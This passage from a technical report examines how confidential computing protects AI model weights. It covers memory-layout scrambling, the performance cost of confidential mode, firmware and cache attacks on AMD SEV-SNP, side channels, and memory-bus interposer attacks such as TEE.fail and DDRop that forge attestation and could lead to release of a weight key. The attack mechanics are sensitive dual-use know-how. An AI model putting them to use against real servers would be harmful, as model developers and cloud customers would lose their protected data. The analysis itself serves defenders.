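Behind these barriers, the weights are unencrypted in HBM. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as controlling access to HBM without encrypting its contents. Buyers may read otherwise in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which states that weights also stay encrypted in GPU memory, but that study measured speed and did not audit any security property.

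Jain and colleagues say that encrypting HBM would slow the GPU prohibitively because it needs its weights quickly for every token, but they don't measure the slowdown. A B200 can read its memory at about 8 terabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid found that one processor core can process at most 13.9 gigabytes per second with AES-256, so keeping up would take nearly 600 cores. Dedicated circuits could do this more efficiently, as they do for NVLink, but they would take up space and power on the chip.

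There is no good evidence that Rubin differs. Nvidia's description of the platform lists encrypted links between chips but not encrypted HBM, and Jain and colleagues mention the Rubin rack only as a larger protected domain. Until Nvidia states otherwise, a buyer should assume that anyone who gets past the access control, by exploiting a firmware flaw or probing the package, can read the weights directly.

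### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

CloakLM tries to make such a memory dump useless by rearranging the weights. Serving software normally stores each layer in one long stretch of memory, in the order in which the model uses it, so a thief with a raw dump can work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM works in three ways:

1. It fills idle capacity on the PCIe connection with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying memory over it.
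2. It loads the layers in random order.
3. It scatters each layer's two-megabyte memory pages around the GPU, and can reshuffle them while the model runs.

The GPU's address tables still direct the model's programs to the right page, so the model's outputs don't change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of weights in contiguous pages fell from 91% to 2%. Reshuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and doing it once every 1,500 steps did not noticeably slow the server.

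To test CloakLM, Jain and colleagues dumped a GPU's memory and tried different orders of its contiguous segments until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With it, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. This is unsurprising, because 64 megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways.

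But a thief doesn't have to guess the whole order at once, because the pages still contain the real weights. If the stolen model is a modified version of a public one, the thief can compare each stolen page with each page of the public model and pick the closest match. For 32 pages, that takes 1,024 comparisons. A model trained from scratch has no public version to compare against, so the thief would have to look for statistical similarities between pages, which may not be enough. GPUs also usually keep their address tables in the same memory as the data, so a complete dump may include the information needed to undo the shuffle. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read those tables.

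Their other test has similar limits. They simulated a tap on the PCIe connection instead of building one, and the target was a small image classifier. The reconstructed copy's accuracy dropped from about 90% to about 50%, no better than chance. The dumps came from L40S cards, which have ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and no confidential mode. The extra PCIe traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, which would matter little to an attacker who has the machine for weeks. It also slowed loading by a little over a second per billion parameters, or about 20 minutes for a trillion-parameter model at the same rate.

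Jain and colleagues aim to make reconstructing the weights cost more than training an equivalent model, and they say they do not promise secrecy. The failure of an eight-hour attempt is far from showing that reconstruction would cost that much. On a confidential GPU, the firewall and link encryption already cover most of what the first two measures address. The page shuffling would still hinder someone who probes the HBM, but anyone with the laboratory to do that can probably also put the pages back in order. CloakLM adds an obstacle with little overhead on GPUs without confidential computing, but a developer shouldn't count it as one of the independent layers that RAND's higher levels require. The tamper-resistant packages in the SL5 draft standard would do more against an attacker who probes the HBM.

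### What the protection costs

One argument for CloakLM is that confidential computing slows a model by 10 to 20%, a figure that Jain and colleagues take from earlier studies. A well-configured Blackwell server slows down much less. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with confidential mode on and off on one server, which had two Intel Xeon 6767P processors with TDX and eight B200 GPUs.

| Model | GPUs | Tokens per second, protection off | Protection on | Loss |
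|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, unpatched software | 1 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 1 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 4 | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 8 | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |

The two single-GPU tests served 64 requests at once, and the MiniMax tests served 32. A second set of runs on eight GPUs gave a loss of 2.8%. Latency followed the same pattern. For Qwen3, the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. For Nemotron, the wait for the first token rose from 1,421 to 1,454 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 21.81 to 22.17 milliseconds.

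Small models slow down by a larger percentage because part of the delay is fixed. The encrypted command path adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor hands work to the GPU. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 such handovers to generate one token for each of eight users. That added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. If a larger model kept the GPU busy for 22 milliseconds per step, the same 2.3 milliseconds would add only about 10%. Serving more users at once also makes each step longer and spreads the delay over more tokens.

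Software can remove most of these handovers by recording a whole step and launching it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 handovers, this cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. Much of Qwen3's loss occurred instead because confidential mode makes the GPU wait while the processor reads back each token, and standard serving software doesn't work around this. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost less than 1% in most tests and 6.5% in the worst.

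Encrypting traffic between GPUs also slows the model, and this slowdown does not shrink with model size. Encryption takes 11 to 18% of the NVLink bandwidth, depending on which part of the GPU moves the data, so models whose GPUs exchange more data slow down more. MiniMax therefore lost less speed on four GPUs than on eight, and four GPUs still reached 94% of the eight-GPU speed. Processing a prompt requires far more exchange than generating a token, so the slowdown is greatest when answers are short. With 256-token answers, the eight-GPU server lost 14.4% of its speed.

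Loading is also slower, because the processor encrypts the weights for each GPU on a single core. Transfers ran at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 without protection. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of the one-terabyte model at the same time, loading takes roughly 12 to 36 seconds instead of 2.4, which matters only at a restart.

Training loses more, about 11 to 13% in two of the three configurations that Asad and Grunseid tried. The third used 8-bit numbers and took 24% longer, which their summary figure of 10 to 13% leaves out. They work for Confidential.ai, and they cite Nvidia, which sells the hardware, as confirming the small loss when answering queries, so an independent repetition would be useful. Pairing runs on one machine is still a sound method, and it explains older and much worse results. On an H200, from the Hopper generation, *EnclaveX*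 (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured a throughput loss of 62.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model serving one request at a time, and 35.0% for 64 requests.

### Two software attacks on AMD's protection

Researchers at ETH Zurich published two attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026 that gave a cloud provider's administrator full access to a confidential virtual machine's memory without touching the hardware. SEV-SNP is mainly meant to stop this kind of attacker.

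Both attacks concern AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small separate processor that sets up and manages confidential virtual machines. It communicates with the rest of the chip over an internal network called the Infinity Fabric. SEV-SNP treats the motherboard's start-up firmware as untrusted, but that firmware configures some of the network's routes.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *Fabricked* that malicious firmware could set these routes so that some of the PSP's writes never reached memory, without the PSP detecting it. The lost writes included those that should have initialised the reverse map table, so the table did not keep the hypervisor out of the victim's memory. The attacker could then read and change that memory, switch on debugging and forge attestation reports.

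The flaw defeats the earlier steps as well as the memory protection. An attacker can get the weight key by sending the key release service a forged report or by reading it from the virtual machine's memory. Neither method requires compromising the GPU.

The researchers told AMD in August 2025. AMD had fixes for its main server processors by mid-December and published the flaw on 14 April 2026. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) speaks of "some Zen 5-based products", but its list of fixes covers older generations too, including the series used in the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested:

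| AMD EPYC series | Date of fix | Minimum SNP version to require in attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 7003 | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, plus a mitigation bit |
| 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
| 9005 | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

A release policy should enforce these minimums. As with DICE, the attestation key changes with the firmware, so a machine running old firmware can't attest that it is running new firmware. The severity score of 5.9 out of 10 is a poor guide to how urgent the update is, because AMD rated the impact on integrity as high but on confidentiality as none, even though Schlüter and colleagues could read any part of the victim's memory.

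*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes the second attack, which makes the PSP work with outdated data. Processors keep recently used data in caches, and normally every part of the chip sees the newest version. A malicious hypervisor could change a setting so that the PSP bypassed the caches. The PSP then read old values from memory, and later writes from the caches could replace what it had written. The attacker used this to forge the PSP's record of a virtual machine and turn on debugging, which again gave full access to the virtual machine's memory.

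*Staleus* needs only control of the hypervisor, whereas Fabricked also needs modified firmware. The Staleus attack worked every time on the two processors tested, an EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135 (Zen 5). The researchers reported it in September 2025. AMD accepted that it was within SEV-SNP's threat model and issued a separate advisory. A developer has to check that advisory too, since firmware that fixes Fabricked does not necessarily fix Staleus.

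More flaws of this kind are likely. The *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* attributes the whole class, including a third attack with its own cause, to interconnects that were designed for performance and don't meet the needs of security. Other parts of the processor have also failed. *StackWarp* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, presents a software attack that breaks SEV-SNP's integrity by shifting a program's stack pointer, which marks where the program keeps its working data.

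Intel's processors are not necessarily safer than AMD's. Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no equivalent of the PSP as its root of trust, but Gu and colleagues cite several other attacks on TDX from 2024 to 2026. Schlüter and colleagues considered Intel's interconnect for the Fabricked study but gave up because Intel does not document how it checks the configuration, whereas AMD's published start-up code helped them find the flaw in its processors. For a developer choosing between the two, how quickly a cloud provider installs firmware updates probably matters more than the number of published flaws.

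### Leaks that bypass the access controls

Side channels can reveal secrets to an attacker who never reads the memory. The PowerHooK attack measures the processor's power consumption in software, through an interface called RAPL. The attackers make the processor speculatively repeat parts of the victim's program, which amplifies the signal and averages out noise, and they can extract bytes of an AES key. In its published response, AMD considers this a new way to exploit known weaknesses and points to a supported configuration of SEV-SNP. A developer can require RAPL to be off as a condition of key release.

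The weight key is most at risk while the model loads. Decrypting a terabyte with AES takes 62.5 billion operations under that key, and each one gives an attacker a chance to take a measurement. Developers can reduce this risk by deriving a separate key from the weight key for each of the model's 200 shards. The virtual machine then uses the weight key only 200 times per load, and a leaked shard key exposes only five gigabytes.

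A hypervisor can also use features meant to divide shared caches and memory bandwidth fairly to watch how a virtual machine uses them. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* treats such observation as outside SEV-SNP's threat model. The serving software therefore has to protect itself, for example with constant-time encryption code, whose running time and memory accesses don't depend on the key.

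An attacker could also use the correlation method described earlier for ML-DSA against the weights on the GPU, because the GPU repeatedly multiplies the same secret numbers by different inputs. An attacker who is also a customer can choose the prompts. Electromagnetic emissions escape through the GPU's package, and neither the firewall nor link encryption reduces them. Gu and colleagues cite 2022 work by Zhan and colleagues on using these emissions to eavesdrop on GPUs.

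Recovering a whole model like this still seems far-fetched. A GPU carries out thousands of multiplications at once, which makes the signal of each one hard to isolate, and the attacker would have to repeat the analysis for a trillion weights. Published attacks mostly recover coarser information. Jain and colleagues list side channels based on power use and on how a GPU switches between tasks, and judge that they typically leak indirect information, under strong assumptions. Several of these attacks recover a model's architecture, which helps a competitor but is no substitute for the weights. According to Asad and Grunseid, Nvidia disables precise timers and profiling tools in confidential mode to limit what software can learn, but this doesn't stop an attacker from picking up signals with an antenna next to the server.

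### What a working TEE does not stop

Even if all the hardware works and nothing leaks, the serving software must accept prompts from strangers, and a bug in it could let one of them run their own code inside the virtual machine. The TEE would then protect the intruder's code along with everything else in it. Attestation would not reveal the break-in, because the processor measured the software when the virtual machine started, and those measurements remain correct. A backdoor in an approved component has the same effect. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, which Jain and colleagues mention, one compromised package could have given an attacker access to the many machines that used it.

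Limiting outgoing traffic is a good defence here. A server that generates 2,500 tokens per second needs only about 10 kilobytes per second to send the text of its answers. If a device outside the virtual machine caps output at ten times that rate, the intruder would need nearly four months to copy out a terabyte of weights. The weight key is small enough to send almost instantly even under that cap, so the software should erase it as soon as the weights have loaded. The release service should also refuse a second request from the same running virtual machine, so that the intruder can't get the key again.

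Insiders can reach the weights without exploiting a bug. Someone with authority to approve new code can add a program that copies the weights, and the hardware will then attest it correctly. An administrator may not need that authority. Schambach and colleagues point out that many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, software for deploying and running programs, and that its administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. They would have the highest privileges there and could read sensitive data.

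EnclaveX attests the AI application separately from the virtual machine around it. A component in the virtual machine's operating system measures the application, and a key service releases secrets only to that application. EnclaveX also disables the functions that would let an administrator dump the application's memory. On the H200, it added no measurable delay compared with ordinary confidential mode. However, the scheme depends on the virtual machine's operating system resisting an administrator who has full privileges within it. A developer can reduce that risk by leaving remote command lines out of the approved software, and the measurement can confirm that they are absent.

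With only a customer account, an attacker can still copy the model's behaviour by training another model on its answers. At 2,500 tokens per second, one server produces 216 million tokens of potential training data a day. Confidential computing can make this copying harder to detect. If customers' prompts are unreadable outside the virtual machine, the developer's usual monitoring tools can't detect that thousands of accounts are asking systematic questions. The developer then has to run the monitoring inside the TEE too, and customers who want private prompts have to trust that the monitor sends out only warnings.

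## Attacks by someone who can reach the memory modules

The virtual machine that serves the model keeps its working data in memory modules, which plug into slots on the server. The processor encrypts everything it writes there, so someone who fits an interposer (a small circuit board) between a module and its slot sees only ciphertext. Researchers have still used interposers to extract keys from Intel and AMD servers, copy a victim's memory and forge attestation reports. These attacks work because server memory encryption lacks two properties that an older Intel design had.

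### What servers gave up to cover more memory

The memory controller encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. *Cipherfix* (2022), a study of software defences, describes AMD's method, which combines each block with a value called a tweak both before and after AES:

ciphertext = AES(K, data ⊕ T) ⊕ T

K is the virtual machine's key, T is the tweak, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. The tweak depends only on the block's physical address, so the same data has different ciphertexts at different addresses, but writing it twice to one address gives the same ciphertext. This is called deterministic encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's servers use a related method with the same weakness.

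Intel's older design was part of Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that protects a single program, called an enclave, rather than a whole virtual machine. On personal computers, SGX changed the tweak with every write, so repeated data gave different ciphertexts. It also guaranteed freshness, meaning that the processor would detect if somebody replaced a block with an older version. *Breaking Trusted Execution Environments via Memory Bus Interposition* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls the server version a step back that Intel took to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

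To provide both properties, the processor can keep a counter for each piece of memory, increment it with every write and include it in the tweak. It also has to protect the counters, or an attacker could restore an old counter together with the old data. A tree of counters protects them in much the same way as the hash tree in LMS, with only the top value stored inside the processor.

If each counter takes up 8 bytes and covers 64 bytes of data, and each step up the tree combines eight counters, a tree covering 512 megabytes has eight levels. A tree covering a terabyte has 12, and its lowest level alone fills 125 gigabytes. The processor may have to check counters at several levels to verify the data each time it reads from memory. Keeping frequently used counters on the chip helps, but it helps less when a program works through a very large memory. According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel discontinued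 SGX on personal computers partly because of its performance.

### How repeated ciphertext gives away a key

Many signature programs process their secret in small pieces and look up a prepared value for each piece. Take a toy program whose secret is a four-digit number in base 4. It first prepares four table entries, for the digits 0 to 3, and each passes through the same block of memory. For each secret digit, it then copies the matching entry into that block. An observer on the memory bus sees eight writes:

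| Write | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, as far as the observer knows | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Ciphertext (shortened) | A7 | 3C | F0 | 58 | 3C | 58 | A7 | 58 |

The observer cannot decrypt any of these values. But the first four writes happen in a known order, so the observer knows which ciphertext corresponds to each digit and can identify the last four as 1, 3, 0 and 3. If the tweak changed with every write, all eight ciphertexts would differ and the observer would learn nothing from comparing them.

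An attacker does not always need a dictionary. Some constant-time code swaps two values if a secret bit is 1 and leaves them in place if it is 0. *CipherGuard* (2025), another study of software defences, describes how this code still leaks the bit, because the ciphertext changes only when the values are swapped.

The dictionary works only for data with few possible values. A random weight key fills two 16-byte blocks, each with 2^128 possible values, so an observer would never have the right entry. The observer would also lack entries for most blocks of weights. AMD (2022) advises programmers that an observer cannot determine the encryption key from ciphertext, even with the matching data, but may learn something about the data by watching one block over time.

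### Earlier attacks on memory

The first attacks of this kind on AMD's protection needed no interposer, because the hypervisor could read the virtual machine's encrypted memory. *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* (Li, Wilke and colleagues) describes how the 2021 CipherLeaks attack broke constant-time RSA and elliptic-curve code in OpenSSL by monitoring the page where a virtual machine saves its registers. In its later Zen 5 processors, AMD added Ciphertext Hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext.

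Researchers had also tapped the memory bus. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) describes Membuster, an attack that recorded only the memory addresses an SGX enclave accessed. Its developers used those addresses to work out which English words a user had looked up in a protected dictionary program. A widely cited estimate from the paper that introduced Membuster put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, which made the attack seem practical only for laboratories and states.

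BadRAM, a 2024 attack, needed much less equipment. heise online's *BadRAM* explains that every memory module has a small chip that stores its specifications. If an attacker falsifies the size recorded there, the processor may treat two addresses as separate when they lead to the same memory cells. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for such duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Some of the same researchers then built Battering RAM, an interposer that creates the duplicates after the check has finished. According to their conference abstract, reposted by cysecstream (2026), the interposer cost $50.

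Battering RAM and WireTap became public in autumn 2025 and worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail and DDRop extended the attacks to DDR5, which current servers use:

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Makes two addresses lead to the same cells | Reading and changing SGX memory; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
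| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records ciphertext | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertext | An Intel certification key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards selected writes | Debug mode and forged measurements on TDX |

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports the cost and results of Battering RAM and the cost of WireTap. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* explains that the key that WireTap recovered lets an attacker pass off any computer as genuine SGX hardware.

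### TEE.fail

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). To find out what a physical attack on current servers costs, Chuang and colleagues built an interposer from second-hand parts and paired it with outdated measuring equipment, for less than $1,000 in total.

The researchers also needed control of the server's operating system. A TDX server needs at least eight memory modules, and the interposer could observe only one of the 16 channels that connect them to the processor. The researchers used the operating system to steer the data they wanted onto that channel and to pause the victim program at the right moments.

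The main target was each machine's provisioning certification key, on which both SGX and TDX depend. An Intel-supplied enclave holds this key, and Intel issues a certificate for it. The key signs the machine's attestation key, which in turn signs attestation reports.

The certification key makes elliptic-curve signatures. For each one, the signer picks a new secret number k and publishes two numbers, r and s. Anyone who learns k can calculate the private key d from a single signature:

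d = (s·k − h) / r

Here h is the hash of the signed message, and all calculations use remainders after division by a public number. To multiply a curve point by k, the signing code prepares a table and looks up one entry for each piece of k, much as the toy program does. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary from the encrypted table, matched the lookups to it and recovered the private key after watching one signing operation.

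The machine had all of Intel's security updates, and Intel's attestation system gave it the highest trust status, "UpToDate". With the machine's certification key, the researchers could approve their own attestation keys and sign reports for any computer, with any measurements they chose. These forged reports also received the "UpToDate" status. Raising the minimum firmware version in a release policy would not have stopped the forgeries, because the certificates came from a machine that already had the newest version.

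They demonstrated this by attacking several services, including dstack, a Phala Network toolkit that runs ordinary software containers in TDX. The researchers ran a language model chat program with no TEE protection, and it still passed both Intel's and Nvidia's attestation. They passed Nvidia's without breaking its GPU, by obtaining a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer and presenting it as their own. This worked because nothing bound the GPU's report to the virtual machine.

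A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can relay it to the other GPU, as in the attacks on attested TLS. Normally, the approved software in the confidential virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU and confirms that the same device signed the report. But if the attacker has forged the virtual machine's report, there may be no approved software running to make that check.

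Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that stores private data under one master key shared by all the computers that validate transactions. They read a node's private key-agreement key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without targeting the certification key. Better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not have prevented this attack, since the leak affects any program that handles secrets in a similar way.

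They also attacked an AMD Zen 5 server with Ciphertext Hiding turned on, which blocks software from reading encrypted memory but does not change the signals on the memory bus. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time elliptic-curve code inside a confidential virtual machine. This result is narrower than the one on Intel because the keys belonged to a program and could not sign AMD attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) later extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation key from Milan, an older generation of AMD processors, though it used a software attack on AMD's security processor.

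### DDRop

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, whereas *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September 2026, uses an interposer to interfere with the memory. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. The DDRop board is compact, works at full speed and takes minutes to install, so it is better suited to an attacker with only brief access to the machine. Once it is installed, the attacker works entirely through software, but they also need control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware.

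The parts cost $159 per system if someone builds ten, not counting development and assembly. Developing such a board takes a lot of skill, but the researchers have published the design and firmware, so another attacker could build on their work.

The interposer makes a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly when the processor next reads it. Suppose a program stores 5 and later replaces it with 8. If the second write is discarded, the program reads 5 and can't detect that the value is out of date. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never has to read or change the ciphertext.

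On TDX, the researchers used this to take over page tables, which map each of a virtual machine's addresses to a location in physical memory. TDX encrypts these tables and lets only trusted Intel firmware change them. The firmware fills each new table with empty entries, but DDRop discards those writes. The table therefore keeps data that the attacker left there earlier, and the processor treats that data as valid entries. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory, including other customers' data and TDX's records about each virtual machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that this step works every time.

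They used this access for two attacks. One turns on debug mode in a victim's virtual machine, which lets the hypervisor read the machine's memory. A bit in the victim's record controls this mode. The attacker can overwrite the record but can't choose the result, because the record uses a different encryption key and the new data decrypts to random noise. Each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the debug bit to 1. If attempts are independent, the chance of setting it at least once in seven attempts is more than 99%.

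Once debug mode is on, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory in plaintext through the normal debugging interface. The attacker then restores the original record. The victim keeps running and its attestation status doesn't change, so a developer who requested a new report afterwards would see nothing wrong.

The other attack forges a launch measurement, the hash of the software a virtual machine started from. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor. The virtual machine's record uses the attacker's own encryption key, so this time they can write exactly what they want, and they replace the measurement with a trusted program's. When the virtual machine requests an attestation report, the server signs the false measurement with its genuine key.

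With TEE.fail, the attacker steals a key and can use it to forge reports on any computer, even after returning the server to its owner. DDRop leaves the key in the server, so the attacker has to keep using that server to forge reports. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than just read data from it.

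The effect is more limited on AMD's SEV-SNP. De Meulemeester and colleagues report making a protected virtual machine continue with old data, without needing a bug in its software, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX. Old data can still do harm. For example, if the write that withdraws a user's permission is lost, the user keeps the permission. The attacker's gain depends on what the victim is writing, so this is a less dependable way to steal a model than copying all of its memory.

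### Intel's two integrity modes

TDX has two modes, which Intel (2026) calls logical integrity and cryptographic integrity. In logical integrity mode, the default, TDX relies on access rules to stop other software from changing a virtual machine's memory. Cryptographic integrity mode also stores a 29-bit integrity value with the data. The processor recomputes this value when it reads the data, and a mismatch shows that something has changed.

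Cryptographic integrity stops the debug attack because data written under one virtual machine's key would match the integrity value expected under another's only about once in 537 million (2^29) attempts. According to The Hacker News, the researchers demonstrated both the debug attack and reading a victim's memory only in the default mode.

Memory integrity protection does not stop the forged measurement, because the attacker's virtual machine uses its own key throughout and the processor computes correct integrity values for the false data. It also does not provide freshness, because an old block still matches its old integrity value.

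| Attack on TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on debug mode to copy a victim's memory | Works | Blocked |
| Forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Works | Works |

The integrity value probably would not prevent TEE.fail either, because it detects changes to memory and TEE.fail extracts secrets without making any. Intel recommends cryptographic integrity as added protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which make two addresses lead to the same memory cells. It offers the feature on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. A developer who rents a TDX server should ask the provider to turn on cryptographic integrity, since it protects a running model's memory from the debug attack, but the key release service would remain exposed to forged reports.

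### From a forged report to the weights

None of these interposers can attach to HBM, which sits inside the GPU's package and has no slots. An attacker who wants the weights can target the CPU's memory instead.

Suppose the eight-GPU server has Intel processors, and a developer releases the weight key using the eight-step procedure described earlier. An attacker who has taken the certification key from one TDX server can forge the virtual machine's report on an ordinary computer, as the forger with a quantum computer would. They don't forge the GPUs' part, but forward the nonce to eight genuine GPUs, which they might own or rent.

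Every check passes, so the service sends the attacker the weight key, which decrypts any copy of the weight file they have obtained. The weights never have to enter a TEE, and the service logs a normal release to a fully updated server.

The equipment used in TEE.fail already exists, unlike the quantum computer. Accepting only listed machines makes the attack harder because the attacker must take the certification key from one of them, but a listed machine's operator is well placed to do that.

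With DDRop, the attacker has to make the request from the tampered server, where a virtual machine with a backdoor presents the measurement of the approved loader. The developer's service receives a genuine signature from a real server, so a list of approved servers provides no protection if that server is on it.

An attacker can use the debug attack after a server has passed every check and loaded the model, by turning on debug mode and copying the virtual machine's memory. Even if the serving software has already erased the weight key, the copy may still contain the session keys for the GPUs. A host that recorded the encrypted traffic while the model was loading could then decrypt the weights, unless the driver had replaced the session keys before the memory was copied.

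AMD servers are not safe from this, even though TEE.fail did not extract their attestation key. In the eight-step procedure, the virtual machine decrypts the weight key with a temporary private key. If that private key is an elliptic-curve key and the code leaks it in the way OpenSSL's did, an observer on the memory bus could recover it and use it to decrypt the weight key. Chuang and colleagues obtained Secret Network's master key on an Intel machine in much the same way. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the attack on a release of model weights. The attacker would have only one chance to observe a key that the program uses once, but observing one signing operation was enough to recover Intel's certification key.

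### Whether post-quantum signatures would have helped

Replacing the elliptic-curve signatures on attestation reports with ML-DSA would have done little to stop these attacks. DDRop makes the server sign a false measurement with its real key, so the signature would be valid under any scheme. The borrowed GPU report was also genuine. In both cases, the service accepted a valid signature as proof of something false, which no signature algorithm can prevent.

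Extracting the certification key is a less clear-cut case. The attack relied on a table lookup in elliptic-curve code. ML-DSA does not multiply curve points and has no equivalent lookup, so the same method would not work on it. This does not show that ML-DSA is safe, because the published attacks on encrypted memory described here target RSA and elliptic-curve code, and nobody appears to have published a test of ML-DSA code against this leak.

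The structure of ML-DSA-87 suggests that a tester should look at the private numbers in S1 and S2, which can each take only five values, from −2 to 2. If a program stores each number in four bytes, a 16-byte block holds four of them and has only 625 possible contents. That is few enough for a dictionary, although the attacker would need to see known values at the same addresses to build one. The random numbers in y are much harder to recognise. Each has about a million possible values, so a block of four has about 2^80 possible contents and will practically never repeat.

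Other parts of the program, such as rounding and comparisons, produce intermediate results with fewer possible values. Even a small leak there could be serious, given the single-bit attack by Bashiri and colleagues described earlier. A supplier that wants to run ML-DSA inside a confidential virtual machine should therefore have the compiled program tested for repeated ciphertexts, which a timing test would not detect.

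Programmers can try to avoid repetition by adding fresh random data whenever the program writes a secret to memory. But Peters, Alich and colleagues say in *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels* (2026) that countermeasures so far have been quite limited in scope and have not addressed the root cause.

The key's location matters more than its algorithm. Intel's certification key was exposed because an enclave used it in ordinary memory. A root of trust like Caliptra keeps its signing key and calculations inside the chip, so an interposer on the memory bus can't observe them. A buyer who asks for ML-DSA attestation should also ask whether the private key ever leaves the processor package. Even if it doesn't, the chip would sign a false measurement if the processor took that measurement from memory that DDRop had manipulated.

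### The dispute over scope

Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings, but both treat TEE.fail as out of scope. Intel points to a 2021 paper in which it stated that its server memory encryption provides limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access. Intel therefore did not plan to assign WireTap and Battering RAM entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies also consider DDRop outside their threat models because it requires physical access.

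The researchers answer, much as Schneier objected, that many customers use TEEs precisely so that they don't have to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue this for cloud customers, and Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain services. Anyone can join these services with a machine at home, as long as it passes attestation, so the machine's operator is the most obvious attacker.

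The vendors have a reasonable engineering case. They published the limitation years before these attacks, and a provider that guards its buildings and searches its staff makes the attacks much harder. Protecting a terabyte of memory against replay would also slow down every customer's workloads, including those of customers who trust their provider. It is too late to add the missing protection to servers already in use. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine of current processors.

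Confidential computing protects data only if the server is in a guarded building, but a standard attestation report confirms the hardware and software without showing where the machine is or who has opened it. A machine still has the status "UpToDate" after someone has stolen its certification key. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and says operators can use platform certificates to show which machines they control. This leaves customers to judge the security of a building they cannot inspect, which may be why they chose confidential computing in the first place.

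How much Intel's and AMD's exclusion of physical attacks matters for model weights depends on who operates the server. A developer that owns its data centre can use the list of excluded attacks to decide what to guard against. If the developer rents servers or installs its model on a customer's premises, the operator may be the adversary, so a passing attestation report from an Intel or AMD server is not enough reason to release the weight key.

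## Guarding the hardware and recovering when a key is stolen

A server can pass attestation with an interposer under one of its memory modules, so a developer needs other evidence that nobody has opened it. De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways an attacker could reach the modules: as an insider with rack access, by tampering with parts before they arrive, or through a legal order to the operator. Guards, inspections and better enclosures each protect against some of these attacks, and careful key management reduces the damage when those protections fail.

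### Locks, inspections and enclosures

Intel and AMD assume that somebody guards the server. In practice, this means locked cages, a record of who enters, two people present whenever a server is open, and cameras that show what their hands are doing. A camera at the door of the hall would miss a technician who fits an extra board during a genuine repair. Guards also don't protect against an attack by the operator, and they will admit officials who have a warrant.

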